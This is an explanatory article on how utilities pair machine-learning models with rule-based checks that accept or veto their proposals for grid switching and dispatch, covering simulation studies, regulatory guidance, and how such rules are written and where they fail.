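# Machine-learning models with rule-based checks in utility decisions

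## What the arrangement is and how it works

Electricity, water and gas utilities decide many times a day which lines to switch, which pumps to start and how much each power station should produce. A few utilities, and many research groups, now give part of this work to a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. Because a bad decision can damage equipment or black out a city, engineers often place a second program, the rule-based check, between the model and the network. The model puts forward a specific action, called the proposal. The check applies tests that people have written and can inspect, then accepts or vetoes the proposal. Papers also call the check a shield, a safety filter or a gate.

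### One switching decision

Suppose one line of a transmission grid is carrying 99% of its maximum current. Disconnecting a second line nearby may relieve it, because electricity spreads over every available path and changing the grid's layout changes how much each line carries. But disconnecting the second line may also overload a third, because the current it carried has to take another route.

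Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built a controller for choices of this kind and tested it in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator of transmission grids. At each step the controller receives the load on every line, the output of the generators, the demand and the current layout. A neural network turns these readings into a score for each available action, which is either to do nothing or to disconnect one particular line, and the action it selects becomes the proposal. The check then simulates the grid one step ahead with the proposed line already open. Write s for the present state, a for the proposal, f for the simulation and ρ for a line's flow divided by its limit. The check accepts the proposal if

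max ρ(f(s, a)) ≤ 0.98,

where the maximum runs over all lines. If even one line would end up above that threshold, the controller vetoes the disconnection and does nothing until the next step.

The simplest response to a veto is to do nothing. Malik also describes a repair in which the check searches a short list of safer actions for the one that differs from the proposal in the fewest control changes. A designer can instead have the system hand the decision to a simpler, better understood fallback controller, as in the Simplex design from control engineering, or to the operator, the person in the control room who is responsible for the network in real time. Once the action or its replacement has taken effect, the system receives new measurements and the loop starts again.

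The check can also work through a list of proposals. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, again working only in simulation, trained a neural network that ranks the available switching actions once a line passes 90% of its limit. An ordinary program then simulates them in that order. The controller carries out the first action that brings the worst line back under 90%, and if none does, it leaves the grid alone. The choice therefore depends largely on the simulation. The network sets only the order of testing, so a poor ranking adds computing time and may lead to a mediocre action, but it cannot lead to one that fails the test.

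### Timescales and limits

Commands reach switches, valves and pumps through operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners at home and in six other countries, divides this technology into layers. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom, local controllers are in the next layer, and the supervisory systems that staff use to watch a plant or region are above the controllers. Predictive models typically run in these layers, while language models mostly run above them in business networks, sometimes using data exported from the operational layers.

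The sooner an action has to happen, the less it can be checked. After a short circuit, protection must begin to isolate the faulty equipment within milliseconds. That leaves no time to propose an action and simulate it, so fixed automatic devices act alone.

Control decisions are made over seconds to minutes. Swissgrid (2026), the operator of the Swiss transmission grid, describes using reserve known as control energy to keep generation and consumption equal, so that the frequency stays at 50 hertz. Operators have a little longer to deal with congestion, the overloading of lines. According to *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021), a line in the Grid2Op simulator disconnects after three five-minute steps above its limit. A simulated controller therefore has about 15 minutes to act. Belgian operators aim to find a switching solution in under 30 minutes,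 according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026).

Scheduling covers the hours and days ahead. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report in *GridOptions Tool* that TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, studies the next day's forecasts the evening before, when a tool may take about an hour to compute its suggestions.

On all but the fastest of these timescales, engineers rely on power flow, a calculation of the flows and voltages that result from a given pattern of generation, demand and network layout. A line's loading is its flow divided by its limit, so a value above 1 is an overload. The stricter N-1 rule requires the network to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element.

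The two tests can give different results for the same network. Suppose two identical lines run side by side from a wind farm to a town, each with a limit of 100 megawatts and each carrying 60. Both have a loading of 0.6. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 120 megawatts, and its loading rises to 1.2. The network therefore breaks the N-1 rule even though both lines are currently within their limits. Malik's controller uses the weaker test, since it computes the loadings that follow from the action without assuming that another line is lost.

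Operators routinely apply the N-1 rule. According to *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), they test the next day's schedule against it and, if they find an overload, can try switching before redispatch, the more expensive step of changing what generators produce. TenneT's control-room teams run such security studies continuously, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). A check built on power flow therefore automates a calculation that utilities already perform in live operation.

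### The model and the rules

Operators have long worked through a version of the loop by hand. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes how they draw on experience to find a remedy and then validate it in a simulation tool. Finding the remedy is the hard part. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) counts 66,918 possible substation rearrangements on a test grid with only 59 lines, too many to try between two meter readings. A trained neural network can score thousands of options from thousands of readings in a single pass. Hassouna and colleagues feed theirs from a simulated grid that reports 4,295 values at every step.

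The network cannot reliably explain its outputs. It computes them from a large number of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a statement an engineer could dispute. CISA lists this among the risks for operational technology, because it makes errors hard to diagnose and decisions hard to audit. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is also generated by the model and may not match the computation behind the proposal.

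By contrast, an engineer can read a rule and test it. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Explainable Decision-Making in Autonomous Grid Operations* (2025), a simulation study without peer review, includes a rule that switches on a nearby capacitor bank, a device that raises voltage, if the voltage at any point falls below 95% of its nominal value. An engineer can try this rule at 94% and 96% and argue about whether 95% is the right figure. The system also logs which rules were active in each decision, so that someone can reconstruct the decision later.

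But a rule checks only what it was written to check. A complete validation of a switching layout would cover currents, voltages, short-circuit levels and dynamic stability (whether the grid settles down again after a disturbance). In the Belgian work on switching, *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* leaves out the last two because computing them for every candidate would take too long. A layout could therefore pass every automatic test and still be unstable. The paper relies on operators to study short-circuit levels and dynamic stability where necessary.

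Four kinds of learned model supply the proposals, or the material for them.

Forecasting models predict demand, wind and solar output, or the coming imbalance between supply and consumption. They are the oldest kind; researchers were already trying neural networks for demand forecasting in 1990 (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*). A forecast can't overload anything by itself, so the check applies to the action that a person or another program bases on it. If the check uses the same forecast, any error in the forecast also affects the check.

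A second kind approximates a calculation that utilities already trust but find slow. Dispatch, the decision about how much each generator should produce, normally comes from an optimisation program that minimises cost within the network's limits. A neural network trained on many solved cases can produce an answer directly from the demand figures. Its answers are close on average, but ordinary training does not guarantee that each one stays within every limit.

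Reinforcement-learning controllers, such as Malik's, learn by trial and error in a simulator that returns a numerical reward after each action. Training adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. The network of Hassouna and colleagues does the same job but learned by imitating a program that simulates every switching action whenever a line's loading passes 90% and picks the one that gives the lowest maximum line loading. The network trained on the simulated results of all the actions, including the rejected ones, and performed 17% better than the program.

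The newest kind is the language-model agent, which takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and calls other software to carry it out. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same request can produce different proposals.

### Penalties in training, and tools that only advise

A designer can also build a limit into a controller's training by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an action causes a violation. The neuro-symbolic study allows rules to be applied either as hard constraints, which leave the controller only the permitted actions, or as soft penalties, which penalise the controller for breaking a rule. The difference matters most for rare events, because training optimises the average reward. Suppose an action earns 2 units of reward and, once in a thousand times, causes an overload with a penalty of 1,000.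 The expected penalty is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, so training favours the action. A large enough penalty would reverse that result, but only if the overload occurs often enough in training to affect the average, and a penalty for a situation that never occurs in training has no effect.

A run-time check tests each action in the network's current state, even if that state was rare in training. This requires a computation at every decision and a model of the network accurate enough for that computation. Many systems both check actions at run time and train the model to avoid unsafe ones. Malik presents the check as the only safety measure, but the reward in that study also penalises overloads.

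Other tools only advise. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) includes a demonstration in which a learned model ranks switching actions for a human operator, who tests a candidate in a power flow simulation and makes the decision. The calculation is the same as in the automatic loop, but the operator doesn't have to run it or follow the result.

TenneT's GridOptions tool, which Viebahn and colleagues ran on real day-ahead data, comes closer to having a check. It discards layouts that would overload a line and gives the operator some 20 to 30 plans to choose from, but it generates them with an optimisation program, not a learned model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that operators used to have full control over suggesting and implementing actions. GridOptions takes over part of the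 suggesting.

Swissgrid, by contrast, turned its control energy tool from decision support into an autopilot between January and May 2025. The tool now selects and activates reserves in live operation, and operators regularly review the results. Swissgrid's account mentions no rule-based check between the tool's decision and its execution, so it is evidence that a utility will let this kind of software act, but not evidence about how such checks work.

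### What "deterministic" means

People nearly always describe the check as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same verdict every time. An engineer can therefore replay a disputed case and find the line of code responsible. But a deterministic check can still be wrong. If someone enters a limit of 800 amperes for a line that can bear 600, the check will approve the same overload every time. The check differs from the model because people wrote its rules and can read them. Determinism does not distinguish the two, since a trained neural network that always picks its highest-scoring action is just as repeatable.

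Malik's simulations show that lines can overload even when a check works as specified. In one set, a line failed at the start of each run. A plain reinforcement-learning controller kept the small test grid running for about 50 of 200 steps. Adding the check raised this to 158, but the check intervened almost 24 times per run and peak line loading still averaged 1.14. The likely reason is that the failure itself had overloaded the grid, and the check could only veto bad actions, not supply good ones. A differently structured controller with the same check lasted all 200 steps, with an average peak of 0.85 and hardly any vetoes. On a larger grid, this system had almost no advantage over the plain controller without a check. Both survived every step, with peaks of 0.87 and 0.88 respectively. These figures are averages over a few simulated runs in an unfinished manuscript, which still contains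 a reminder to insert its charts, so they are little more than illustrative.

Fixed barriers against dangerous actions are much older than machine learning. In a substation, an electrical interlock stops a worker from closing an earthing switch onto a live conductor. A protective relay trips a circuit breaker when the measured current exceeds a set value. In 1980, engineers proposed switching as a remedy for overloads, according to the review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026). Utilities already use switching in automatic corrective schemes, according to the Idaho National Laboratory's page *Transmission Topology Optimization*. The wider discipline of functional safety, whose core standard is IEC 61508, deals with protection that must work automatically. Designers must first identify the hazards, then decide how much each protective function must reduce the risk, and finally show that the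 equipment achieves that reduction.

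## Why utilities adopt it

Utilities use learned models because their networks now need more decisions, and produce more data, than control-room staff can work through by hand. They add rule-based checks because one bad decision can cost more than thousands of good ones save, and because the utility is responsible for that decision whether a person or a model made it. Most utilities also have much of the check already, in the form of equipment limits, interlocks and simulation software.

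### More decisions than people can search

From 2022 to mid-2024, a working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied the growing use of machine learning in network operation. The group hoped machine learning could ease challenges such as data overload, new operating scenarios and a rising mental load on operators.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists faster power-flow calculations as a potential use of machine learning, though it calls its assessment preliminary. ERCOT runs the grid that serves about 90% of Texas's electricity demand and handles roughly 1,250 generating units. It uses security-constrained optimal power flow, a calculation that looks for the cheapest dispatch that satisfies the N-1 rule. The calculation takes so long that ERCOT restricts the range of studies it runs in real time. ERCOT thinks machine learning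 might speed it up and allow more studies.

Growing demand also pushes utilities to adopt machine learning. The Californian utility PG&E expects its electricity consumption to double in five to ten years. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, PG&E's chief executive, Patti Poppe, claimed at a company event that machine learning could limit the growth in peak load to 10% by coordinating rooftop solar, batteries and similar small resources on the existing network. PG&E has not yet shown this in operation.

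A fast model does not help much if checking its proposals is slow. If the model produces a proposal in one second but an engineer needs ten minutes to check it, the utility still makes only one decision every ten minutes. Automating the check removes that delay, but it also removes the engineer who would have noticed something odd. CISA and its partner agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

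### Unequal costs of error

A good switching or dispatch decision usually saves a modest sum. A bad one can damage a transformer or cut off a town. Suppose that each good action saves $500 and each bad one costs $5 million, and let p be the share of the model's proposals that are bad. Without a check, the model pays for itself only if

(1 − p) × 500 > p × 5,000,000,

which allows about one bad proposal in 10,000. Now add a check that stops 95% of the bad proposals and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. The condition becomes

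(1 − p) × 0.90 × 500 > p × 0.05 × 5,000,000,

and the model can be wrong about once in 560 proposals. The utility gives up a tenth of the savings and in return can tolerate a model that errs about 18 times as often. The figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them much. Whenever a mistake costs thousands of times more than a success brings in, a check that is itself rather crude can pay for itself.

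The check also reduces the amount of testing the model needs. As a statistical rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that a model errs less than once in 10,000 proposals would therefore take about 30,000 trials without an error, while showing that it errs less than once in 560 would take about 1,700. The utility must then show separately that the check stops 95% of the bad proposals this particular model makes. If the model and the check both rely on the same wrong line limit, the check may stop none of the resulting errors.

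### Who answers for the outcome

In North America, power companies must comply with reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces. Companies face substantial penalties for unintentional as well as intentional violations, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026). The lawyers leave open whether a violation carries the same risk of penalties when it results from an AI-driven decision as when it results from a human one. Until a case settles this, utilities have little reason to expect leniency for AI-driven decisions.

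When NERC sets a penalty, it considers the company's compliance history and whether the company reported the violation itself, cooperated with the investigation and had a compliance programme. A documented check on every automated action could help a utility show that it had such a programme, although the check would not excuse the violation.

A utility could also face civil claims after an equipment failure or a grid disturbance. Claimants could accuse it of negligence for inadequate oversight, testing or validation, or sue the model's vendor over a defective product. According to Mondaq, standard liability and property policies may exclude losses that AI causes, so a utility that acts on an untested proposal from the model might have to pay for the resulting losses itself.

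CISA and its partners advise utilities to log the model's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to identify the AI system in those logs separately from ordinary machine and user accounts. An investigator can then see whether a person or the model issued a command. The agencies acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulators require one.

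A rule-based check supplies part of the audit trail with little extra work. Its log might show that at 14:05 the model proposed opening line 12, that the simulation put line 7 at 1.04 times its limit, and that the check blocked the action because this exceeded its threshold of 0.98. An auditor can see from the entry why the system allowed or refused the action, but not why the model proposed it.

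Fixed rules also suit the way utilities control changes to their software. NERC's cybersecurity standards require strict change management for systems with access to important grid equipment, and according to Mondaq, companies that update AI models frequently may struggle to comply. A utility can review a new version of a short rule book line by line, which it cannot do with a retrained neural network. The model still has to meet the standards, so the rule-based check only eases the problem.

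### Limits that already exist

Utilities can usually build the checks from rules and studies they already use. Engineers have set current limits for lines and pressure limits for pipes, and they routinely run N-1 studies. Much of the new work is running the model's proposals through these existing checks before any reach the equipment.

The check is easy to write, but running it can take a lot of computation because each proposal needs its own simulation. ERCOT's difficulty with real-time studies suggests that a thorough simulation can be the slowest part of the process. The check also needs good data, and ERCOT reports that much of the data its applications accumulate is incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and difficult to access. ERCOT raises this as an obstacle to machine learning, but a rule that compares a flow with a limit also fails if the recorded flow is wrong.

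### The official advice of December 2025

The most detailed government advice on AI in operational technology comes from CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and their partners, who published it on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary, and the agencies state that it does not override existing legal duties.

Utilities are advised to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before using AI. If a utility still prefers a learned model, it should test the model first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems that include actual hardware, and only then on the live system.

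For operation, the agencies call for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They also want utilities to set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, for example when the model's outputs fall below performance or safety standards. A utility might let the rule-based check reject individual proposals, but suspend the model once the check has rejected 30 of the last 100.

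The agencies also advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. A rule-based check alone does not meet this recommendation, however good its rules are, because it does not involve a person in the decision. Swissgrid's autopilot for reserves departs from this advice, but Swissgrid introduced it months before the guidance appeared, and no Swiss agency helped write the guidance.

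The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can fabricate plausible but false information. A few months earlier, ERCOT had been more hopeful, describing language models that interpret the state of the grid in an emergency and recommend actions such as load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system). But in the same paper, ERCOT lists missing safety guardrails and a lack of adaptation to physical principles among the models' weaknesses. The two positions are compatible as long as an operator has the time and means to reject the recommendation, which is hardest to ensure in an emergency.

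The agencies treat failsafes as only part of the answer. They write that adding AI to operational technology inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, so a utility should add these failure modes to its existing safety and incident plans, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the model.

### What utilities run today

Reliable adoption figures are scarce, partly because few regulators have asked for them, but research opinion is easier to find. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Marot, 2024) drew on a survey of 110 experts and concluded that system operators had to change how they do research and development to move faster with AI while keeping high standards of testing and safety. This conclusion reflects what experts thought was holding the field back in 2024 and doesn't measure how many systems were installed.

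The live uses that companies have described are mostly forecasts and inspections. By August 2025, ERCOT had deployed two machine-learning forecasting tools, one for the energy stored in batteries across its system and one for the demand of large flexible consumers. Both update hourly and forecast up to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect errors in market prices. ERCOT describes adoption as slow, partly because the models are hard to interpret and explain.

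Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI in customer service and to spot potential equipment problems, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of recent coverage. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data about vegetation. A wrong answer in these jobs can waste a crew's day or leave a tree too close to a power line, but it cannot open a circuit breaker.

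Some demonstrations come closer to controlling the network. The software company Utilidata has put a chip and a learned model into electricity meters, where they read the state of the local network 32,000 times a second. Utility Dive reported that a joint study by Utilidata and the University of Michigan found that utilities could use this to quickly steady the voltage swings caused by electric-vehicle charging. Because Utilidata took part in the study, it is weaker evidence than an independent trial would be. Yingchen Zhang, Utilidata's vice president for product, said that utilities cannot yet use such models' suggestions because they lack the necessary technology and communications.

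None of these accounts describes a rule-based check that automatically accepts or vetoes a learned model's proposal in live operation. Swissgrid's autopilot acts without a person approving each step, but Swissgrid mentions no such check. The controllers described by Malik and by Hassouna and colleagues include one but have run only in simulation. Some utilities may use automatic checks without publicising them, since they have little to gain from publishing details of their control software. It is therefore unclear from public sources how common such checks are in live operation.

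### What regulators ask for

Several American states are trying to fill that gap. On 24 March 2026 a member of Arizona's utility commission opened a docket, or formal case file, on using AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026). EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) reports that regulated electric and gas utilities and two classes of water utility must explain how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment procurement. The commission expected to hold a workshop in October.

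According to Mondaq, Arizona was the only state with such an inquiry in August 2026, and no state commission had yet issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations. New York's Public Service Commission followed on 17 September. It gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to submit an inventory of every AI system in their operations, and told them to disclose the policies and procedures that govern those systems. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that the reports will then be due twice a year and will help the commission judge what future regulation is needed.

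The title of Arizona's docket mentions efficiency and reliability. New York's regulators put more weight on danger, listing hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" among their concerns, according to Utility Dive. Their order also defines an AI system very broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Read literally, that definition could include the rule-based check as well as the model. CISA and its partners use a similar definition, and they count some conventional control logic and a class of safety systems as AI that doesn't use machine learning. A utility in New York might therefore have to list both the model and the check.

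In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to review how utilities use AI. They cited statements by Avangrid and Eversource Energy about adopting AI tools, and the review would cover electric, gas and water systems (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). Tong's office knows that Connecticut utilities use AI but says the extent is not public (WSHU, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). The petition requests information about each system, the level of human oversight, the protocols that govern its use, and outside vendors.

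These inquiries concern disclosure, so a utility could satisfy New York's order by reporting that it runs a machine-learning model with no checks. However, the commission intends to compare the utility's procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks and might object.

The European Union has gone further and written duties into law. Its AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk, which can require conformity assessments, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists these uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to Annex III uses, including utilities' safety components, and the later one to AI in products that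 EU product-safety law already covers, such as machinery.

Not every learned model in a control room is a safety component. A demand forecast that helps a trader buy electricity probably isn't one, while a model that decides when to shut a valve to prevent a burst main is much more likely to be one. A model that proposes switching actions to relieve overloads falls between the two, and whether it counts may depend on what the utility relies on it to prevent.

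The American industry is also preparing a common method. On 6 August 2026 EPRI (2026), a non-profit energy research organisation, announced SAFERai.power, which has more than 25 founding members, including Con Edison, NERC and the grid operator PJM. They plan to produce a framework of risk scenarios, failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, templates for vendors and utilities to record their evidence, and an open-source tool for assessing each use. If they do this, a utility could compare its check with an agreed standard for the same job. So far the initiative has not published test results.

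### The case against

Some utilities may not need the learned model. TenneT's GridOptions tool, for example, produces its switching plans with an optimisation program, and CISA and its partners advise considering established technology before AI. Combining a model with a check is also more complicated than using either alone, and engineers have to maintain both.

Rules need regular maintenance. ERCOT has used a rule-based program to find errors in its market prices. It describes the process as time-consuming and prone to errors, and says some problems could go undetected for more than six months. In response, ERCOT developed a tool that combines statistical tests with learned models. The rule-based program looks for faults in prices and does not approve control actions, so it is only loosely comparable to a safety check. But a check on a power network also needs regular maintenance, because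 the utility keeps adding lines, replacing transformers and revising limits.

A check also blocks useful actions, and when bad proposals are rare, most of its vetoes may be mistakes. The hypothetical check above stops 95% of bad proposals and 10% of good ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, then out of 10,000 proposals it would stop nine or ten bad ones and 999 good ones, so fewer than one veto in 100 would be correct. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false alarms with true ones for the AI system itself, and warn that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further errors. Engineers who see hundreds of pointless vetoes will want to loosen the rules. A veto can also be risky, since an overloaded line may disconnect while the controller does nothing.

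The last objection is that a good check can make a poor model look better than it is. If the model makes 50 proposals a day and one in 560 is dangerous, it proposes something dangerous about every 11 days. The check stops 95% of these, so a harmful action gets through only once in some 11,200 proposals, or about every seven months. Managers who look only at the record of incidents could see six months without an incident and decide to give the model more to do. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and a long period without incidents would make that more likely. The log of vetoes records the dangerous proposals that the check stopped, but each appears among roughly 56 harmless ones stopped by mistake, so somebody has to review the vetoes to tell them apart.

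## Where the rules come from and how they are written

Engineers take most of a check's rules from equipment data, operating standards, safety procedures and the law rather than writing them from scratch. The source of a rule usually determines who may change it and whether anyone may override it.

### Four sources

Equipment ratings protect the hardware. Current heats an overhead line, and a hot line sags towards the ground and can permanently lose strength, so its limit in amperes is in effect a temperature limit. Transformers have a similar limit, set by the temperature of their oil and windings. A generator has a ramp rate, the speed at which it can change its output without undue strain.

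System limits keep the network as a whole working. Voltage has to stay within a band around its nominal value, and frequency close to 50 or 60 hertz. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists watching these limits and responding to breaches among the standard tasks of American control rooms. Some system limits are also set by law. When four large British generating units failed in quick succession in 2008, frequency was outside its statutory limit for nine minutes, according to Vaiman, Hines and colleagues (2013).

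Interlocks and switching procedures protect crews, often by controlling the order of actions. Before anyone works on a line, staff have to disconnect it at both ends, confirm that it is dead and earth it. Campos, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence-driven protocol for secure and standardized maneuver control in electrical substations* that handwritten switching plans can run to more than 100 actions. They also trained a neural network to find errors in the records of 54 real switching events, with an accuracy of about 83%. That might help a reviewer, but it is far too low to replace an interlock. Utilities can't simply copy each other's procedures, because many common switching practices varied among the 133 utilities that EPRI surveyed in 1998 and 1999.

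The last group consists of legal and service obligations, such as a ban on disconnecting a hospital or a household that depends on a ventilator. The check needs a list of protected customers and the lines that supply them, because calculations of flows and voltages can't identify these customers. The list goes out of date whenever a protected customer moves. Water and gas utilities have their own additional limits, such as those on chlorine and pressure.

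### From a sentence to a test

The rule "Do not overload the transformer" is clear enough for a person, but before a program can check it, an engineer has to specify the transformer, the measured quantity, the limit and its unit. The engineer also has to specify whether the test applies to the network as it is now or as it would be after the action. Most rules concern the state after the action, which the simulation supplies.

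The simplest test is a fixed bound. If Vᵢ is the voltage at point i after the action, as a fraction of the nominal voltage, a typical rule is

0.95 ≤ Vᵢ ≤ 1.05 for every point i.

Other bounds depend on the state of the network or the weather. A line loses heat more slowly on a hot day, so it can carry less current. Suppose a line may reach 75°C and can carry 800 amperes when the air is at 25°C. The heating grows with the square of the current, and the cooling is roughly proportional to the difference between the temperatures of the line and the air. At an air temperature of T, the limit is therefore about

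I_max(T) = 800 × √((75 − T) / 50).

This gives 947 amperes at 5°C and 716 at 35°C, so a proposal to put 750 amperes on the line would pass at the lower temperature but not at the higher one. Utilities' calculations also include wind and sunshine, which this formula leaves out. A state-dependent limit makes better use of the line than a fixed one, but it depends on a sensor. If the thermometer shows 5°C on a 35°C day, the check will allow 32% more current than the line can safely carry.

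A third kind of rule covers a period of time. Circuit breakers wear out with use, so a utility might allow a breaker to operate no more than four times an hour. Let uₖ be 1 if the breaker operates in minute k and 0 if it does not, and count the proposal itself as an operation in the present minute t. The rule is then

uₜ + uₜ₋₁ + … + uₜ₋₅₉ ≤ 4.

The sum covers the last 60 minutes, not the hour on the clock. If the count restarted at 14:00, the breaker could operate four times between 13:56 and 13:59 and four more between 14:00 and 14:03, eight operations in eight minutes, without breaking the rule. The check also has to store a record of past operations, including those by staff and protective relays, and keep that record when its computer restarts.

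Some instructions are hard to turn into measurable rules. NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) tried to define remedial action schemes, which automatically carry out pre-programmed responses to specified faults. One regional body exempted any scheme that automated what an operator could do "in a reasonable amount of time". The NERC committees rejected a general exemption of this kind because they could not express it in concise, measurable terms.

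They had more success with the distinction between "wide-area" and "local" effects. Each region drew it differently, so they proposed electrical thresholds instead. Under these, a scheme counts as significant if, for example, its failure could cut off at least 300 megawatts of demand beyond what the original fault disconnects. Anyone can apply that test, but it puts a loss of 299 megawatts in a different class from a loss of 300.

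### The format of a proposal

The check can apply such tests only if the model's proposal is exact, so a usable proposal is a record with fixed fields. It might contain the action "set output", the generator's identifier GN-14, the value 120, the unit megawatts, a start time of 14:05 and an expiry time of 14:10. Before testing any limits, the check can reject a record that names unknown equipment, lacks a unit or has expired. The expiry time matters because someone may have changed the network's layout since the model read its data.

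Suppose the model instead writes "reduce the north generator by 20". This could mean 20 megawatts or 20%, and there may be two generators in the north. Another program has to interpret the sentence before the check can test it. If the generator is producing 200 megawatts, the first reading reduces it to 180 megawatts and the second to 160. The check may correctly approve 180 while the equipment receives the command for 160.

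If a language model does the interpreting, the system has a second learned model, and the check may not detect its mistakes. For example, the check might find that reducing generator GN-14's output is safe when the first model selected GN-15. The designer can avoid part of this problem by having the first model fill in the fields and sending the approved record, unchanged, to the equipment. The model can still enter the wrong generator, but the check then tests the same command that the equipment will receive.

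### Lists, margins and missing data

A designer can restrict a model's actions with an allow-list, which names everything the model may do, or a block-list, which names everything it may not. If the utility installs a new circuit breaker, a model restricted only by a block-list can operate it at once, before anyone has considered the consequences, whereas a model with an allow-list can't operate it until someone adds it to the list.

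Block-lists are also hard to complete. NERC's proposed definition of remedial action schemes listed 13 exclusions. In comments NERC (2014) collected, an industry group objected that the drafters could not identify every scheme to exclude and that companies would keep finding more. Those exclusions defined a term, but a list of forbidden control actions has the same weakness. Malik's controller avoids it by choosing from a fixed list of allowed actions, though that list may lack the most useful action in an emergency.

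Designers also have to decide how close to a limit the model may go. A margin, such as the 2% in Malik's check, can cover errors in the simulation. If the real flow can be up to 3% higher than the simulated one, a threshold of 97% of the limit keeps the real flow within the limit.

Margins compound when several people set them independently. Suppose the equipment engineer holds back 5% of a line's capacity, the simulation developer 3% and the control room 2%. The model can then use only 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 90%, of the line, even though nobody chose a 10% margin. Recording each margin separately from the underlying limit makes the combined reduction visible.

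Missing data can make a rule that looks correct fail. Many programs store a missing reading as NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. When the loading is missing, the rule "reject if the loading is above 1" therefore accepts a proposal, while "accept only if the loading is at most 1" rejects it, even though an engineer would read the two rules as equivalent.

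It is better to decide rule by rule how a check handles missing data than to reject every affected proposal, because a rejection can leave an existing overload in place. If the position of an earthing switch is unknown, the check should reject any proposal to energise the line, since a crew may be working on it. If a voltage reading is missing, the check could apply a wider margin to a value from the state estimator, a program that calculates conditions across the network.

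The data can also contain two different values for the same item. In November 2006 a German operator switched off a line without properly checking the N-1 rule. According to Vaiman and colleagues, a line connecting its network to a neighbour's had different relay settings in the two areas, which the operator had not taken into account. That line tripped, and the failures that followed split the European grid into three parts. A check that had only one of the two settings could have missed the difference too.

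### When two rules conflict

Suppose a line into a town is carrying 108% of its limit and the town's voltage is 0.96 of nominal. The model proposes opening a second line nearby. In simulation, this would bring the overloaded line down to 92%, but the power would take a longer route and the town's voltage would fall to 0.94, below the minimum of 0.95. The check therefore rejects the proposal. The overload remains, and losing the line could be worse for the town than the low voltage.

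Here the rules forbid both the proposal and the present state of the network. One response is to accept any action that reduces the largest violation, but the result then depends on how violations are scaled, which looks like a technical detail. The line is now 8% over its limit and the voltage would be about 1% under its minimum, so the check would accept the proposal. But the voltage may only move 0.05 either side of nominal, and the shortfall of 0.01 is 20% of that allowance. On that scale the low voltage is the larger violation, and the check would reject the proposal.

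Ranking the rules openly is clearer. A utility might never allow the model to break a rule that protects crews, but let it accept a voltage between 0.93 and 0.95 for ten minutes if a line is more than 5% overloaded and no listed action satisfies both limits. Engineers can debate those figures and managers can approve them. Control-room staff make many such judgements without writing them down, and Cassiadoro and colleagues found that they typically evaluate risk without dedicated tools. The model could also search for a better action, such as opening the line and switching on a capacitor bank to raise the voltage, but ranking the rules will not produce that action by itself.

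### How transparent a large rule set stays

A check that accepts a proposal only if every rule passes is fairly easy to explain, even with hundreds of rules. A single failed rule explains a veto, and adding a rule can turn an acceptance into a veto but never the reverse. It is much harder to see what the rules still allow. A set of 300 rules contains 44,850 pairs. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, but any pair might rule out every useful action in some state of the network. Software can search for such states, but only among those its model of the network can represent.

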